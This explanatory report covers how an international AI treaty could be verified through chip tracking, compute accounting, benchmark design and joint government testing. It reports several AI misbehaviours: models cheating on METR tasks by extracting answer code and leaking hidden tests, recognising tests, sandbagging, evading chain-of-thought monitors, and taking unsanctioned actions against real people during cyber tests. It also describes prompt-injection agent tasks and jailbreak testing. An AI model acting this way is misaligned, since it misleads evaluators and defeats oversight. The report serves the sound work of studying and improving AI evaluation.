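Some researchers would have governments monitor chips. Chips are physical objects that inspectors can count, and few companies make the advanced ones. Scher and Thiergart think tracking chips from the factory would be more reliable than searching for secret data centres. Inspectors could visit known data centres, count the chips and install cameras to check that none leave. These measures need little new technology, but countries would have to let the inspectors in.

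A chip could also help to prove where it is. A server sends it a message, and the chip replies with a signature that only it can produce. Light covers about 300 kilometres in a millisecond and no signal travels faster, so a reply within 10 milliseconds shows that the chip is no more than 1,500 kilometres away. Several servers in different places can narrow down its position. This physical limit will hold however long a treaty takes, but someone who extracts the chip's secret key can produce its signature elsewhere. The method therefore depends on the chip's resistance to tampering, which designers would have to keep improving as attackers learn.

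Compute accounting is a way to check what chips are used for, which their location does not show. A data centre would keep a register of its work. Inspectors would check the entries and could rerun some of the declared work on computers that both sides trust. If the verified work accounts for nearly all the available computing time, too little remains for a large secret training run.

The accounts would have to be very accurate. At the same speed per chip as before, a data centre with 100,000 chips could perform about

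100,000 × 0.4 × 10^15 × 31.5 million seconds ≈ 1.3 × 10^27

operations in a year. A secret run of 10^26 operations would take up about 8% of that capacity, and one of 10^25 operations only 0.8%. Inspectors would therefore need to account for more than 99% of the computing time to rule out the smaller run. If training became three times as efficient, the unexplained share would have to shrink to about a third to give the same assurance. The hardware may stay in place for years, but the amount of unexplained activity that matters gets smaller.

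Inspectors could also limit what the chips can do together. Training a model across many chips requires them to exchange large amounts of data, while running a finished model to answer questions in text requires much less. Scher and Thiergart suggest linking a group of, for example, 128 chips with fast connections and allowing only a slow connection to anything outside the group. The group could then run a model but could not contribute efficiently to a large training run. They think this would need only minor changes to existing technology. But the limit would work only while training needs much more data traffic than running a model, and new methods of distributed training could narrow that difference.

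*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) proposes using several methods so that one can make up for another's weaknesses. Inspectors could rely on security features in the chips, on devices that record the data passing between chips, and on sensors that measure signs of activity such as power use. States could also set up whistleblower programmes, interview employees and use their own intelligence services. The proposal covers only large operations, with thousands of chips running for several months, and is meant to keep the developer's code and data confidential.

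After a literature review and 18 expert interviews, Baker and colleagues conclude that each of these methods could eventually provide meaningful evidence on its own. But the hardware methods could probably be evaded until researchers solve a long list of problems, such as how to confirm from data traffic that a cluster ran only the work its owner declared. Governments could start whistleblower programmes and interviews with much less preparation, although a state determined to cheat might intimidate its employees or pick loyal ones.

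This preparatory work would suit an interim body. It could test prototypes at volunteer data centres and invite experts to defeat them, much as the test-ban commission ran competing xenon detectors side by side before certifying any. Scher and Thiergart expect that developers could design and test one kind of secure monitoring processor in less than two years and then fit it to existing chips. Most of the other methods they examined also need years of research. If this work began only when the treaty took effect, members would have binding rules but few reliable ways to check compliance.

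Hardware monitoring can support model testing by showing that the testers have the right model. Otherwise, a developer might submit a weaker model for testing and release a different one. Some chips can run code in a sealed environment that allows only programs both sides have approved and keeps the model's weights from the testers. If the chips are secure enough, the testers could confirm that the developer later runs the same model for the public. Scher and Thiergart caution that current chips may not withstand attacks by a government with large resources.

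But monitoring the hardware cannot show what a model can do. Baker and colleagues acknowledge that even a perfectly verified computation figure or test score does not show that the rule addresses the danger. Two models can learn different things from the same amount of training, and a small later round of training may change a model's behaviour without using enough chips to attract attention. A copy of the weights can also run outside the monitored data centres, so inspectors would need strong protection against theft as well as chip records.

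## How long AI tests stay useful

A secure chip can help inspectors confirm that they have the right model, but they also need a test hard enough to measure what the model can do. Several prominent test suites became too easy for the best models within a year and a half of launch, and one did after little more than three months.

The table gives four examples. METR, a non-profit research group that tests AI models, made the first two suites, which consist mostly of software tasks. FrontierMath Tier 4 is a set of very hard mathematics problems from the research group Epoch AI. SWE-bench Verified tests whether models can fix faults in real programs. Each suite's end date is when its owner or a leading developer stopped relying on it to measure the best models.

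| Test suite | Launch | First sign of trouble | End of usefulness | Lasted | Main cause |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| METR's Time Horizon 1.0 | March 2025 | December 2025: very wide error range for the best model | January 2026 | 10 months | Too few long tasks |
| METR's Time Horizon 1.1 | January 2026 | February 2026: error range of 5 to 66 hours | May 2026, for readings above 16 hours | 3 months | Saturation |
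| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | June 2026: Epoch corrects faulty problems | September 2026 | 14 months | Saturation |
| SWE-bench Verified | August 2024 | February 2026: audit by OpenAI | February 2026 | 18 months | Answers seen in training, faulty items |

METR can still use Time Horizon 1.1 for weaker models. In November 2026 it also released an update with tasks that would take people far longer, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). But the title of METR's account, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly and are getting harder to measure* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), suggests that the update has not permanently solved the problem of measuring more capable models.

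### Saturation

METR measures a model's ability by the length of the tasks it can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced this measure, the 50% time horizon. It is the time people with relevant expertise typically need for tasks that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a two-hour horizon might finish such a task in minutes, because the two hours are how long a person would need.

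To find the horizon, METR fits a curve to the model's successes and failures. If h is the horizon and s describes how quickly success falls off as tasks get longer, the model's chance of completing a task that takes a person t hours is

1 / (1 + (t / h)^s)

which is one half when t equals h. The failures on long tasks show where the curve drops. If a model solves nearly everything, the curve could drop almost anywhere beyond the longest tasks, and the estimate becomes very uncertain.

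Time Horizon 1.1 had 228 tasks, but only 31 would take a person eight hours or more. In February 2026 METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, with a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours (Cotra 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). Cotra, who works at METR, had forecast in January that the best horizon would reach about 24 hours by the end of the year, but by early March she thought this was much too low. On 8 May METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* and posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable.

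The formula for the computer export limits could have roughly predicted when the test suite would stop being useful. In this case, the limit is the longest horizon the suite can measure, and the starting point is the best model's horizon.

When METR (2026) released the suite, it put the horizon of Claude Opus 4.5 at 5.3 hours (320 minutes) and the doubling time since 2024 at 89 days. The formula gives 89 × log₂(16 / 5.3) ≈ 141 days. METR had first published a figure for Opus 4.5 on 19 December 2025, 140 days before the notice. Such a close match is luck, especially as METR later lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20%. But the calculation shows that an evaluator gains little time by adding somewhat harder tasks, because doubling the length of the longest tasks extends the suite's life by only one doubling time, here 89 days.

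An interim body therefore could not write a test suite when the treaty is signed and still rely on it when the treaty takes effect. METR estimates that horizons have doubled every 131 days since 2023, which is slower than the rate since 2024. Even at the slower rate, horizons would grow about 2,300-fold in the four years that the Chemical Weapons Convention took to enter into force. The suite would then need tasks that take one person about 18 years of full-time work.

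When FrontierMath Tier 4 began, the best model solved only about 5% of its problems. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a corrected edition, solving all but one of the 43 problems, as QbitAI reported in *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Astra then solved the last problem that no AI had solved, and Epoch declared the set saturated.

Tests with many dependent steps can saturate especially fast. The UK AI Security Institute has a simulated network attack with 32 steps. Suppose a model has the same chance of completing each step and one failure ends the attempt. At 90% per step, it would finish the attack in 0.9^32 ≈ 3% of attempts, and at 99% in about 72%. Evaluators who count only complete attacks might see almost no progress for a long time and then find the test nearly solved. They would notice the improvement earlier if they also recorded how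 many steps the model completes.

### Leaked answers and faulty items

A model can also score well because the answers were in its training data. Cybersecurity evaluators often use capture-the-flag challenges, in which the player breaks into a computer to find a hidden piece of text. These are easy to score automatically, and the results of public competitions show how well people do. But Ghanem (2025) points out in *Cyber Range Design at UK AISI* that players like to publish their solutions, so the answers are effectively available online. UK AISI commissioned its own challenges even before it started adapting public ones.

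A test item can lose value even if its exact answer never leaks. *How to game the METR plot* notes that METR's data had only 14 tasks in the one-to-four-hour range, where the best models of 2025 fell, and that the topic of each was public. A developer could train a model on similar problems, perhaps without meaning to raise its METR score. If the model could otherwise solve seven of the 14 and this training helped it solve three more, its success rate in that range would rise from 50% to 71%. A reader objected that the overall trend rests on six years of data and similar results elsewhere. This defends the trend well, but does not make a single model's score more reliable.

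SWE-bench Verified had both leaked answers and faulty problems. OpenAI audited the benchmark and found that leading models had seen some of the problems in training. It also examined 138 of the 500 problems that models often failed to solve, and found that at least 59.4% of those 138 had flawed tests that reject correct solutions, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*. At least 82 problems, or about 16% of the full set, were therefore faulty. On these, a model could have lost marks for a correct solution, while one that remembered the expected solution would have passed.

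Faulty items matter more as models improve. If 5% of the items in a suite are impossible to pass, they account for a tenth of the failures of a model that scores 50%, but half the failures of one that scores 90%. Evaluators may then mistake faults in the test for limits of the model.

Careful test makers also find many faults when they recheck their work. Within a year, METR removed 15 of the 170 tasks in its original suite and revised 53, a total of 40%. In most cases the description was confusing, the scoring was wrong or a model could easily get the points without doing the work. For 26 of the revised tasks, METR changed its estimate of how long a person would need. In June 2026 Epoch published corrections for errors that affected 42% of all FrontierMath problems. An AI testing body would have to budget for repairing tests as well as writing them.

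### Better elicitation and old results

Even with a sound test and an unchanged model, a later evaluator may get a very different result. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, which at first exploited only 5% of the buffer overflows in a test called CyberSecEval 2. Buffer overflows are programming errors that let an attacker write data beyond the memory set aside for it. Researchers in Project Naptime then gave the model a better scaffold, the tools and instructions that let a model work step by step. It exploited 71% on the first attempt and all of them when allowed several attempts.

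A finding that a model can do something will therefore usually outlast a finding that it cannot. The later result overturned nearly all the earlier failures but didn't contradict the successes. Barnett and Thiergart conclude that evaluations can give a lower limit on a model's abilities but no upper limit. An interim body could keep its positive findings about an old model on file for years. It would have to date its negative findings, record how hard the testers tried, and review the findings when someone found a better scaffold.

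The effect is sometimes smaller. When METR moved its tests to new software, it ran the same tasks on five models in both systems. The estimate for Claude Sonnet 4.5 rose from 122 to 164 minutes and the estimate for OpenAI's o3 fell from 94 to 78, while Claude 3.7 Sonnet's hardly changed. All the differences in these estimates were within the wide error ranges, but GPT-4o and o3 had significantly higher task scores with the old software, so part of a score comes from the software rather than the model.

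Evaluators may also be unable to repeat an old test. METR re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models in its earlier data. Some models were no longer publicly available, some needed large changes to the software, and others were too far behind the leaders to be worth the effort. An interim body could arrange for developers to keep each tested model, or store copies itself if it had somewhere secure enough.

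A change in the statistical analysis can also change old results. METR (2026) reports that the choice of method mattered more as models solved more of the suite's tasks. When METR corrected a mistake in its analysis, recent models' time horizons fell by 20%, while older models' horizons changed less. METR had kept its data, so it could make the correction without running the tests again.

### Cheating and the choice of score

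When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, it had to decide how to count cheating, which it defines as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using a strategy that the task forbids. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it put code into its trial submissions that revealed the hidden tests METR would use to score it. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic scaffold.

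The estimated horizon depended on what METR did with these attempts:

| Cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Counted as failures | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Counted as successes | more than 270 hours | beyond the range the suite can measure |

The highest figure is at least 24 times the lowest. At a doubling time of 131 days, that gap would equal more than a year and a half of progress. METR considered none of the three a robust measurement.

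Each way of counting attempts in which the model cheated has a drawback. METR's standard method counts them as failures, so it measures how often the model does the task as instructed. But a model that cheated may have been able to solve the task honestly, so this method can understate its ability. Counting cheating as success treats finding the answer key as equivalent to days of skilled work. Leaving out those attempts avoids both assumptions, but it removed all the data for several long tasks, the ones METR most needed.

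METR instead used benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and the long-term trend to judge that the model was not far beyond its competitors and could not fully automate AI research. A treaty body could also combine several kinds of evidence, but it should decide how to count cheating before it sees the results. Otherwise a government could argue for whichever figure suited it. The body would also have to standardize the instructions given to the model, because METR thinks that their wording and the scaffold's prompts affect how often models cheat.

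### Models that recognise a test

An AI model may recognise from a prompt or an artificial-looking network that it is probably in a test, and this can change what it does. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. It makes testing AI different from monitoring underground explosions, which send out the same waves whether or not anyone is recording them.

METR observed that GPT-5.6 Sol reasoned about the test environment and showed substantial awareness of its situation. OpenAI later reported more signs of evaluation awareness in GPT-6.2 Astra than in GPT-6 Astra, in the newer model's November 2026 safety report, which the blogger thezvi quotes in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. In some tests, GPT-6.2 Astra was also better at evading monitors that read its chain of thought, the written reasoning a model produces before it answers.

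Thezvi expects that future Astra models will always recognise tests unless OpenAI changes course. A comparison of two models is too little evidence for "always". The reported increase in test recognition may also leave out some cases. Evaluators can easily count how often a model writes that it suspects a test, but they need other methods to detect when it recognises one without saying so.

A simple calculation shows how awareness can distort a test. Suppose a model behaves badly in a share r of real situations but never when it recognises a test, and that it recognises a share a of the tests. Evaluators will measure a rate of

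(1 − a) × r

If a model behaves well whenever it recognises a test but badly in 10% of real situations, and it recognises half of the tests, the measured rate of bad behaviour is 5%. If the next model is just as bad but recognises 90% of the tests, the measured rate falls to 1%. The new model would seem five times safer, although it had only become better at spotting tests. Evaluators therefore have to measure how often a model recognises tests before they can interpret its results, much as monitors of the nuclear test ban have to measure civil xenon emissions before they can interpret a xenon reading. Unlike those emissions, which don't depend on the detector, a model's ability to recognise a test may improve if it is trained on descriptions of that test.

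A model that knows it is being tested can also deliberately do badly, for example on a hacking test, which lowers its measured abilities. Barnett and Thiergart think that training the model on correct examples might bring out hidden skill with known types of software weakness, but not with a type that only the model has discovered, because nobody could write the examples.

Some evaluators test whether a model will do harm when it apparently could do so unnoticed. Harmful behaviour reveals a problem, but if the model does no harm, evaluators cannot tell whether it is well behaved or has recognised the test. METR took some reassurance from the obvious misbehaviour of GPT-5.6 Sol, since it suggested that OpenAI could detect more serious problems too. METR would be more worried if future models showed much less of it, because they might have learned to avoid detection. METR thinks ruling this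 out requires deep access to a developer's internal systems, which traditional pre-release tests do not provide.

### Measures that outlived their tasks

Some of the ideas behind these tests have lasted better than the tasks. METR has continued to measure tasks by how long they take a person through two versions of its suite and the update of November 2026. OpenAI has adopted the same measure for its own work. *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that in October the company's coding agents completed 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%.

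OpenAI applied the measure to everyday work instead of a fixed test suite, so there were no test items to leak. But *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026), a Russian news report on the same figures, relays OpenAI's warning that staff may have given the agents different tasks as the models improved. The figures understate progress if staff moved on to harder work, and overstate it if staff learned which jobs the agents do well.

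The time a task takes people is also an uneven measure of its difficulty for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed the results of 26 AI systems on METR's 228 tasks. It found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes were almost equally difficult for AI, whereas outside that range difficulty rose steadily with the logarithm of human time. Raising an AI system's time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases.

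The differences between kinds of work are larger. METR (2026) reports that horizons for visual computer use, such as clicking through a program, were 40 to 100 times shorter than for software tasks. In a set of paid programming jobs, OpenAI found no correlation between a job's price and a model's success, although the price should roughly reflect the hours of work. A treaty clause that referred to "tasks of 16 hours" without naming the kind of task would be too vague to enforce.

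In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam makes a similar objection to forecasts based on METR's measurements. He argues that real work is much messier than benchmark tasks. He also argues that the length of task OpenAI's agents could handle in-house, at an 80% success rate, grew far more slowly from June to October than those forecasts implied. METR also cautions that its tasks are cleaner than ordinary work. A horizon can still be useful for comparing models under the same conditions, but it poorly predicts how much of a job they can take over.

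Another idea that has survived is the human baseline, a record of how people perform on the same tasks. Evaluators need baselines to judge whether a model adds anything to what a person could do alone. METR pays experienced professionals to try the tasks, and generally gives them the same instructions and tools as the AI. UK AISI compares models either with people or with other leading models. AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems* lists some of the choices involved in setting a human baseline, such as the participants' expertise, time limit and internet access. A later evaluator can reuse a baseline only if someone has recorded these choices.

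METR measured human times for only five of the 31 longest tasks in Time Horizon 1.1 and used estimates for the rest. The pseudonymous analyst ErnestScribbler (2026) examined how much such uncertainties matter in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Counting people's failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the typical difference between people could change them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. The trend is therefore more robust than the individual horizons, though ErnestScribbler could not check whether METR had given the harder tasks to more skilled people, which might also affect the trend.

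### Linking old tests to new ones

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines scores from many tests, so that the record can continue when one of them saturates. A simplified version shows the principle. Give every model an ability a and every test a difficulty d, and assume that the model's expected score is

1 / (1 + e^(d − a))

Evaluators can compare two models that took different tests if a third model took both. Suppose model A scores 50% on an old test and model B scores 88%. If the old test has difficulty 0, A's ability is 0 and B's is about 2. B then scores 12% on a new test, so that test's difficulty is about 4. If model C scores 50% on the new test, its ability is also about 4. This puts C about 4 points above A, although the old test would be too easy for C and the new one too hard for A.

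The comparison depends on B's score on the old test being accurate. If B had seen some of the answers and would otherwise have scored only 73%, its real ability would be 1, and the estimate of C's ability would fall from 4 to 3. A body that linked its tests this way would want several models to take both the old and the new test, and it would have to run them before the old test saturated or the models became unavailable. Errors could still accumulate over many links. If developers trained their models on problems like those in most of the tests, all the links could be wrong in the same direction.

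Developers and evaluators still used linked scales in late 2026. OpenAI's best models have improved by 16.4 points a year since August 2025 on its internal version of the index, according to the Russian report, compared with Epoch's general estimate of 14 points a year since late 2024. METR used Anthropic's own version in an investigation published on 5 November. METR found that the scores of Anthropic's models had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before (confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8), according to The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development*. These figures cover different models and periods, so they don't contradict one another. An international body would still need one version that every party accepted, with agreed rules for adding and removing tests.

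Such rules are increasingly needed because test makers keep revising their suites. The benchmarks in OpenAI's charts for GPT-6.2 had version numbers such as 1.0.6, 2.0 and 5.0.1, according to thezvi's *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*. Two scores from tests with the same name are comparable only if the tests are the same version or somebody has linked the two versions.

### Private and regenerated items

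Keeping test items private protects them from leaking into training data, but it takes work. METR uses private tasks, so when it tests an openly available model, it needs a computing provider that does not retain data. UK AISI tries out prompts and tools on one set of tasks and uses a separate set for the final score. Otherwise, testers might tune their methods to particular items and overestimate what the model can do elsewhere.

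Private test items still saturate, and their faults can go unnoticed for longer because fewer outsiders can check them. An interim body could reduce this risk by publishing items after it retires them, so that outsiders could look for errors in its past findings.

Test builders can also generate new items from a common pattern. Some tools build practice networks by combining weaknesses from a stock in different ways, so a model can't simply remember the solution to a new network. But Ghanem explains that it is hard to produce a coherent network this way. In a real company, for example, a document on one computer may describe the layout of another part of the network, and an attacker has to make the connection. Many existing practice networks also suited older AI systems or human trainees, and gave the attacker too few choices.

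UK AISI therefore decided to design its own networks. They run several operating systems, contain misleading clues and have monitoring that a careless attacker would trigger. Such networks may also be harder for a model to recognise as tests, though this needs checking. Regenerating test items seems most useful against memorisation. It does little against saturation unless the new items are harder, and it may copy one design fault into hundreds of items.

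### The cost of new tests

Running an existing suite is fairly quick. METR attempts each task six times, for a total of about 1,000 runs, and then checks for cheating and technical faults. The whole process takes at least one to two weeks. UK AISI has planned one to two weeks for automated tests, including the report, and several weeks for studies with experts.

Writing a new suite takes longer, partly because people have to try the tasks. If an interim body wanted 30 tasks of 16 hours each and had three people complete every one, it would need

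30 × 16 × 3 = 1,440 hours

or about nine months of full-time work for one person. If horizons continued to double every 131 days, equivalent tasks a year later would be nearly seven times as long. The same number of tasks would then require around 10,000 hours, or five working years. These figures leave out failed attempts, the design of the tasks and the computers to run them on. Expert estimates of the human time would save most of this labour, as they did for METR's longest tasks, but at the price of less certain results.

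Most tasks in METR's original suite took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 progress report* (2026), so its staff had to build new ones as models improved. AI might eventually do some of this work, but it was not yet good at it in late 2026. METR asked models to design new evaluations, and its staff considered none of the results useful. At OpenAI, agents succeeded in 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 29% of those that involved building environments for training and testing models. An interim body would still need people who can judge whether a test is good.

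## Shared procedures and software in the AI institutes' network

Government testers already share some of the work of choosing and running tests. Nine countries and the European Union belong to a network of AI institutes that has held three joint testing exercises and published a best-practice document. No treaty obliges them to cooperate, so the network gives some idea of what testers can agree on before their governments commit to anything.

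### Ten members and a new name

The US AI Safety Institute founded the network in November 2024 and hosted its first meeting in San Francisco. The members are Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. China is not a member.

The members met in Vancouver in July 2025 and in San Diego that December, alongside NeurIPS, a large AI research conference. After San Diego, they renamed the network from "International Network of AI Safety Institutes" to "International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science", and the UK became coordinator, according to the UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward*. The US institute had already dropped "safety" from its name in June, when it became the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI).

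The network's membership stayed the same, but the members describe its purpose differently. The British minister for AI said the network's mission was to make trust the foundation of progress. CAISI is part of NIST, the US standards agency, and NIST's *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026) lists "counter authoritarian influence" as one aim of American participation. An interim body that wanted China as a member could hardly take over the network as it stands, but it could use the network's published methods.

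In February 2026 the members published eight points of consensus and five open questions. They agreed, for example, that evaluators should state their aims in advance and report how they drew out a model's abilities. UK AISI's *International consensus and open questions in AI evaluations* lists the open questions, including how much evaluators should disclose about dangerous capabilities and how to test a whole AI system instead of only the model inside it.

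The institutes last met in Seoul in July 2026, alongside another research conference. The network completed its first best-practice document at the same time, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). The institutes of Singapore, Canada and France also published papers on three of the open questions. Members planned to write further guidance, particularly on agents. They also make agreements in pairs. In May 2026, the British and Australian institutes agreed to collaborate on evaluation practice and share research findings, according to UK AISI.

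### Three joint exercises

The network's exercises moved from school mathematics to agents within nine months. The third had two parts, which the table lists separately.

| Date | Models | Tests | Who took part |
|---|---|---|---|
| October to November 2024 | Llama 3.1 405B | Mathematics, reading comprehension, questions in 14 languages | US, UK and Singapore ran the tests |
| February 2025 | Mistral Large, Gemma 2 | 699 prompts in each of ten languages | All members except the US |
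| July 2025, leaks and fraud | Two unnamed models as agents, two as judges | 156 tasks in each of nine languages | Singapore led, with most other members |
| July 2025, cybersecurity | Two unnamed open-weight models | 119 hacking and coding tasks | UK, EU and Australia ran the tests; Canada, Kenya and South Korea helped analyse them |

The International Network of AI Safety Institutes' *Improving International Testing of Foundation Models* describes the first exercise. Members acknowledged that two of the three tests were probably saturated, but they wanted to practise working together. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Americans measured 96.4%, the British 94.8% and the Singaporeans 89.9%. When the teams shared code and transcripts, they found that their programs extracted answers differently and allowed the model different amounts of text for its reasoning. After corrections,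 Singapore's score rose to 96.2%.

On SQuAD2.0, a reading test in which some questions have no answer, debugging could not remove the gap between the institutes' scores. The American institute had the model reason step by step and spent time improving its instructions, and the model scored 82.7. With basic instructions, it scored 77.5 in Singapore and 73.3 in the UK. The 9.4-point difference between the American and British scores was more than twenty times the uncertainty either institute stated, because their error ranges did not cover the choice of instructions. If a treaty had set a threshold of 80, the same model would have exceeded it only in the American test.

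Only the US institute ran the 14-language test, and it gave the model worked examples in English for every language. Members concluded that testing should involve native speakers, and the second exercise did. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) describes that exercise, in which the institutes translated English prompts into nine languages, including Cantonese and Telugu. The prompts covered privacy, intellectual property, violent and non-violent crime, and jailbreaks, which are attempts to get a model to break its safety rules.

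Safeguards in other languages were usually slightly weaker than in English but stayed within about 10 to 15% of the English results. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest. In Malay, Telugu and some other languages, the models sometimes gave a warning and then part of the harmful instructions. In French, Japanese, Korean and Farsi, they tended to avoid a blunt refusal, which Vij and colleagues attribute to politeness. A grader who looked only for an explicit "no" could misjudge both kinds of answer, so native speakers checked the scores another AI model had given.

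### Lessons carried over to agents

*International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports that the third exercise kept this general method. Singapore again ran the language tests on Moonshot, its open-source evaluation software, and human annotators again compared their judgements with those of AI judges. The institutes used two AI judges instead of one and hid the judges' verdicts from the annotators, who had complained that seeing them could influence their decisions. The institutes also dropped Cantonese and Malay and added Hindi.

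The institutes had to replace most of the test content when they moved from chatbots to agents, because a test for a chatbot does not show what an agent will do. A question that began "how can I do this" became an instruction to do it. The agents also needed tools, such as simulated email and banking functions. Translators had to decide which parts of the code to translate, and if they changed a name in a task but not in the tool, the tool failed.

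In some tasks the user asked for something harmful. In others the request was harmless, but a file the agent had to read contained a hidden instruction to send private data to a stranger. The larger model acted safely in 46% of tasks on average and the smaller one in 23%. The best result in any one language was 57%, compared with about 99% for the best category in the previous exercise.

These figures reflect an agent's technical skill as well as its safety. An agent could fail a harmless task because it could not operate the tool, and in English it failed to carry out about 30% of harmless tasks. A more skilful agent might therefore get a better safety score by making fewer technical mistakes. It might also complete more of the harmful requests that a less skilful one would fail to carry out. Scores for each type of task, which Seah and colleagues recommend, would help to separate these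 effects.

Vij and colleagues used a single run for most of their results and recommended several runs, but the language tests of the third exercise again used one run per model and language. With only 156 tasks, a change in three outcomes would shift a pass rate by about two percentage points. The AI judges also remained unreliable. UK AISI's *International joint testing exercise* reports average disagreement with people of about 23% for one judge and 28% for the other.

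For the cybersecurity tests, the institutes repeated each task ten times. They used a version of the hacking test Cybench written by CAISI, the US member. The United States did not take part in the exercise, but the other members could still use its code.

Most changes to the set-up made little difference. Removing one of an agent's tools or rewording its instructions had no significant effect. Raising the temperature, a setting that makes a model's output more random, reduced one model's success. That model is Model E in the full report by Seah and colleagues but Model F in UK AISI's summary. The full report is more likely to be right, because it includes the statistics and an explanation of why Model F was less sensitive.

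The testers also varied the token limit, which caps how much text an agent can process and produce in one attempt. Model E hit the limit in about 81% of its failed attempts at Cybench, but doubling the limit from 2.5 million to 5 million tokens brought almost no extra successes. UK AISI concludes that evaluators should set the limit above the point where more tokens stop helping, which was below 1 million for these two models. Stronger models may make good use of far more tokens, so an evaluator who reused a limit based on these two models could underestimate them.

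Testers must also agree on what to count. On the coding test Intercode, Model F solved 45 of the 79 tasks in some attempts but not in others. If an agent succeeds with probability p in each independent attempt, its chance of succeeding at least once in k attempts is

1 − (1 − p)^k

An agent that succeeds in 20% of attempts at a task has an 89% chance of solving it at least once in ten attempts. Two institutes with identical results could therefore report different success rates, one 20% and the other 89%, and both would be accurate. The 89% figure is more relevant if an attacker can try repeatedly undetected, and the 20% figure if the attacker gets only one chance.

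### The best-practice document of 2026

*Best Practice*, from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, is written for third-party evaluators, meaning testers other than the model's developer. It explains step by step how to carry out automated evaluations, in which a program or another model marks the answers.

Evaluators first write down why they are testing and exactly what they want to measure, such as the ability to answer graduate-level science questions. They then survey existing tests and check whether each test's questions match the purpose, whether the best models already score near the maximum, and whether the answers may have leaked into training data. They should read some of the questions themselves instead of relying on the test's description.

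The third step is the protocol, which specifies the questions, instructions, settings and scoring. Scoring should be the same for every model, but instructions can differ, because those that suit one model may bring out less of another's ability. Evaluators who want to know the most each model can do should adapt the instructions to it, while those comparing how models respond to a particular instruction must keep it fixed. The three institutes in the first exercise could have settled their SQuAD2.0 disagreement beforehand by agreeing whether they were looking for the model's best performance.

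For elicitation, the network recommends tuning and scoring on separate items, as UK AISI does, by dividing a test into three parts. Evaluators run initial trials on two to five items, use 70 to 80% of the items to improve their instructions and settings, and keep the remaining 20 to 30% for the final score.

This division works better for long lists of questions than for agent tasks. If a model's true success rate is p and the final part has n items, the typical chance error in its score is

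√(p(1 − p) / n)

If a quarter of a 1,000-question test is used for the final score, that leaves about 250 questions, and the standard error for a model that gets half of them right is about 3 percentage points. Cybench has only 40 tasks, so a quarter is ten, and the standard error for a model that gets half of those right is about 16 points. The network calls the percentages a rule of thumb and notes that the absolute number of items matters more.

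Evaluators then write the code, give each version a number and begin with small trial runs. During the full run they keep complete logs and record the model's version, the company hosting it and all settings. They continue debugging during the runs by reading transcripts for mistakes, cheating, unintended refusals and signs that the model has recognised a test. They also compare early results with published scores, because a hosting company may be running a degraded version of the model, for instance with its weights rounded to save memory.

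The document leaves out a good deal:

- agents, although many of the practices apply to them too
- safeguard testing, in which evaluators try to get around a model's protections
- human uplift studies, which measure how much a model helps people with a task
- building new tests
- interpreting results

It also excludes assessments by experts and tests of how a model tends to behave.

### General advice and fast-moving gaps

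Much of the document will probably last because it is general. Scientists kept tuning data separate from final data long before AI testing began, and tests of models in 2030 will presumably need the same precaution. But rules this general settle few disputes about particular results. Two governments could both follow the document and still disagree about whether a model is dangerous, because it doesn't cover how to interpret results.

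Two of the omissions do fall where the technology changes fastest. Agents gain new abilities and tools from one model to the next, and people keep finding new ways around safeguards. In early August 2026, weeks after the Seoul meeting, UK AISI announced that it had changed its evaluation protocols. MLex's *OpenAI, Anthropic incident prompts UK evaluation overhaul as AI risk shifts* (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic models had taken unsanctioned actions against real people and organisations during the institute's cyber tests. The best-practice document mentions isolated test environments and switching off internet access, but it refers evaluators elsewhere for the details of testing agents.

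Some omissions have reasons other than speed. The network chose automated tests because new evaluators will probably start with them. Human uplift studies use controlled trials, an old and stable method, but each study takes a lot of time and many participants. Interpreting results is also politically difficult, because a government may not want a foreign institute to decide what counts as dangerous.

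The document's most awkward gap may be its lack of advice on building tests. Evaluators who follow it will notice when a test is saturated, but they will not learn how to make a harder one. In August 2026, NIST published a draft that could help. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes it as a four-stage method for designing assessments, including assessments of agents, to suit an organisation's aims.

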